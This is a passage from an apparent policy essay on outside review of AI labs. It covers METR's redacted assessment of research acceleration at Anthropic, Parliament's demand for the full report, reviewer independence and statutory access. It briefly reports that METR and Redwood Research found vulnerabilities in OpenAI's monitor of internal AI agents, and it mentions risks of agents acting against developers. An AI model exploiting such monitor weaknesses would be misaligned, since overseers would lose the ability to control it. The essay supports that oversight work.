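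Reviews don't always need redactions this heavy. Earlier in the year, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that none of the four companies held back anything important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The most likely reason for the difference is that a rival gains little from learning that another company's agents misbehave, but could gain a lot from learning which methods are improving fastest.

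### The two versions of the August report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. In an August report on the risks from its models, Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main products and systems, and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

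The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also said it was plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold. METR, which got its figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in this version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

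A reader of the public version could reasonably have assumed a figure of 1.5, and so expected the research to take much longer to reach the threshold of 2 in the company's safety policy. If the factor was rising by 0.05 a month, it would have taken ten months to reach 2 from 1.5, but less than three weeks from 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But readers did not learn until 5 November, almost four months later, that the company might already have crossed its threshold. At twice the earlier pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months.

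The report also left outsiders to work out whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold since July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, wrote that she thought it had. She also wrote that she hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, so she was reading much the same text as everyone else. The threshold also uses a different baseline from METR's main comparison. It requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, so if March 2024 to October 2025 was a slow period, METR's doubling wouldn't be enough. When Cotra wrote this, Anthropic had said in its S-1 only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended version of 10 November, it said that it had met it.

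### When METR disagreed

METR had already shown it was willing to fault Anthropic's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the evidence didn't adequately support it.

The argument relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, questions that were too coarse, and wording that could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and cause some of the same dangers, long before it could do the research alone.

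Small surveys are especially poor at showing that something is absent. Suppose a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. If 14% of all its researchers would have said yes, a random group of 20 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). A single missing answer also matters more than it seems to, because if it were a yes, the company could no longer report that nobody said yes.

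METR agreed with the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field of research in the months since its release. It also expected Anthropic to revise the published report.

Outsiders could use this review more easily than the one in November. They could understand why a small survey is weak evidence without seeing the answers, and some of the evidence that reassured METR was public. But they couldn't check the review fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR didn't assess whether the company was right to leave this evidence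 out.

### Parliament asks for the full report

The British Parliament has since tried to see what Anthropic redacted. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI on 13 October. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first session, in which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of those companies, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond.

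On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the complete METR report by 4 December. The letter allowed the company to justify each redaction instead, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this reason for all the redactions without discussing them individually. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

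Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee that has to judge the risks to the country. He also thought Anthropic's answer reinforced the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, the deadline has not passed.

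Byrne's second letter largely addresses the reason Anthropic gave, because rivals learn nothing from a document that only a committee reads. Anthropic could still worry about leaks. The committee has 11 members, and perhaps 20 people would see the report, including staff and advisers. If each independently had a 1% chance of leaking the contents, the chance of a leak would be about 18%. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting members read a copy in a supervised room, or by asking them to nominate two or three specialists to read it for them.

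Byrne's complaint about competition is harder to assess because two different motives would lead Anthropic to redact the same passages. It may want to protect its lead, or it may fear that faster rivals would leave everyone less time to make AI safe. But a company that redacted only for safety would have little reason to refuse a reader who could keep the passages confidential, so Anthropic's answer to the second letter should be more informative than its answer to the first.

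If the committee saw the evidence, the public still wouldn't, but it would get a second opinion from people whose jobs don't depend on Anthropic. Members of Parliament aren't AI researchers, so even with good advisers they might conclude only that METR had described the material fairly. That would still be useful, because the main confirmation now comes from Anthropic. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many of them matched his own, in a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. Anthropic would presumably have objected if METR had badly misread its figures, but its agreement is no check on the figures themselves, because METR got them from Anthropic.

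The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require the company to hand over what it knows. Mowshowitz supports this, although he praises Anthropic for giving METR access and would accept the redactions if the report couldn't have existed without them.

### Confirming a weakness and measuring a pace

Confidential review worked more smoothly for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. The companies didn't publish the details, but they had told the US government before the announcement. The US then briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

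The public knows even less about this evidence than about METR's, but it has better grounds for believing the confirmation, because checking whether a claimed weakness exists takes very little discretion. Specialists who have the method can check its mathematics and perhaps try it on a small example, and other competent specialists should get the same answer. Someone who measures the pace of research has to choose the tests, the starting date and the scale, and reasonable people will choose differently.

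Likelihood ratios show how much difference this could make. Suppose government specialists would confirm a real weakness 95% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. Their confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 95, and would raise a reader's probability that the weakness is real from 50% to about 99%. Suppose also that a reviewer would report "about twice as fast" 60% of the time if the true figure was 2, and 30% of the time if it was 1.4. For a reader who had thought those two figures equally likely, this report would raise the probability of 2 from 50% to only about 67%, even if the reviewer was honest.

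The agency's confirmation isn't a wholly separate check, because the agency learned of the discovery from the US government. The agency also said that it saw no immediate threat, which is partly a forecast of what attackers will be able to do and when. Outsiders should have less confidence in that assessment than in the existence of the weaknesses.

Even a yes-or-no question can be hard to answer, because showing that a system has no faults is much harder than showing that it has one. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. They could prove each vulnerability existed by demonstrating it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this, and no three-week exercise could show that nothing else was wrong. Anthropic's claim in February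 that the risk was very low was hard to establish for the same reason, because it was a claim that something wouldn't happen.

Asking whether the pace of progress has passed a threshold doesn't help much if the pace is close to that threshold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has doubled its speed. The interval excludes 1, however, and the lowest of METR's alternative estimates was 1.1. A reviewer can therefore be much more confident that Anthropic's measured progress has sped up than that it has sped up by any particular multiple. Forecasters need the multiple, because a 10% increase and a near tripling lead to very different dates.

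### Reviewers who need permission

METR noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Refusing payment frees a reviewer from dependence on fees, but it doesn't solve this problem, because METR's usefulness to the public depends on access that any company can withdraw.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says reviewers should be expert at assessing advanced AI and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These requirements are sensible but hard to meet together, because people who understand the research well enough to review it are people the companies want to hire. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

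Adding reviewers makes it less likely that the evidence is misjudged, but doesn't help if the company's figures are misleading. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a reviewer misjudges the evidence and a separate 10% chance that the figures are misleading. The conclusion is then sound 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If a second reviewer works independently, and a misjudgement survives only when both make it, the chance of a misjudgement falls to 4% and the conclusion is sound 86% of the time. A third reviewer would raise this only to about 89%. It can't exceed 90% however many reviewers read the same figures, so at some point it is better to pay someone to check how the company produced them.

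Anthropic is expanding its work with outside evaluators. In October it said it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, was working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It said it wanted evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These steps could make reviewers better informed, but they help the public less, because Anthropic also said it couldn't share everything relevant to its safety work, such as information about computing and training.

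Cotra (2026) thinks this emphasis on letting reviewers verify things is partly mistaken. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She would rather reviewers investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the reviewers weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions.

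She gives three practical reasons. Competing companies find it hard to share safety methods privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn mostly from what the others publish. Scientists outside the industry have less to gain from speed and might balance it differently against safety, but they can't contribute if they don't know what is happening. And if reviewers publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough review from a friendly one, so a company can easily choose a friendly reviewer.

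Cotra accepted that redactions would make perfect openness impossible, but she thought METR had come fairly close in its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. She wrote that a careful reader's interpretation should be "about as good as mine". Six weeks later, METR published an assessment that left out most of its best evidence. This suggests that openness is hardest to get on the questions that matter most for timelines, though it doesn't refute her argument.

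Thorsten Holz complained that outsiders couldn't discover, reproduce or verify what happened inside the labs. METR's assessment helps with discovery, because the public now knows about an acceleration it could otherwise only have guessed at. But a university researcher still can't reproduce the estimate from the full data or verify the 80% figure. To check the estimate, outsiders would need the evidence itself or enough access to run their own tests.

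### What a law could require

A reviewer with a legal right of access would not need permission. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published nine days before Byrne's first letter, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of the gaps in British regulation. It also covers independent verification of safety claims, controls on models used internally by companies, mandatory incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. With powers like these, a regulator could have insisted on the check of computing power that Anthropic dropped.

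But a regulator that reads everything in confidence may be no freer than METR to tell the public what it saw, even though it has a stronger right to see the evidence. A law would also have to say what companies must publish. It could require a few measurements that are useful to forecasters but of little use to rivals, such as each internal model's score on an agreed index and the date when most of the staff could use it. Fixing the list in advance would prevent a company from leaving out awkward results. Rivals would learn how far ahead the company was but not how it got there. The company might still object, because news of a large lead could push rivals to hurry.

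Better data might not settle the argument about timelines. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks existing evidence is insufficient and better access to measures of automated AI research would be valuable. But its paper *When AI Builds AI* also warns that people who disagree about the future of AI research make different assumptions about how that research works, so they may interpret the same new data differently. Tadepalli and METR already interpret the public part of the Anthropic assessment differently.

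This would become a practical difficulty if governments limited the speed of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps build better AI. White wrote in the letter to Parliament that Dario Amodei wants AI safety legislation to include such a limit so that people stay involved. A regulator would have to measure a company's speed to enforce it. If the law allowed twice the earlier pace, METR's main estimate of 1.9 times would put Anthropic just within the limit, but METR's other analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic would presumably argue for an estimate below the limit. To argue for a higher one, the regulator would need much of the evidence that Anthropic has so far declined to show Parliament.
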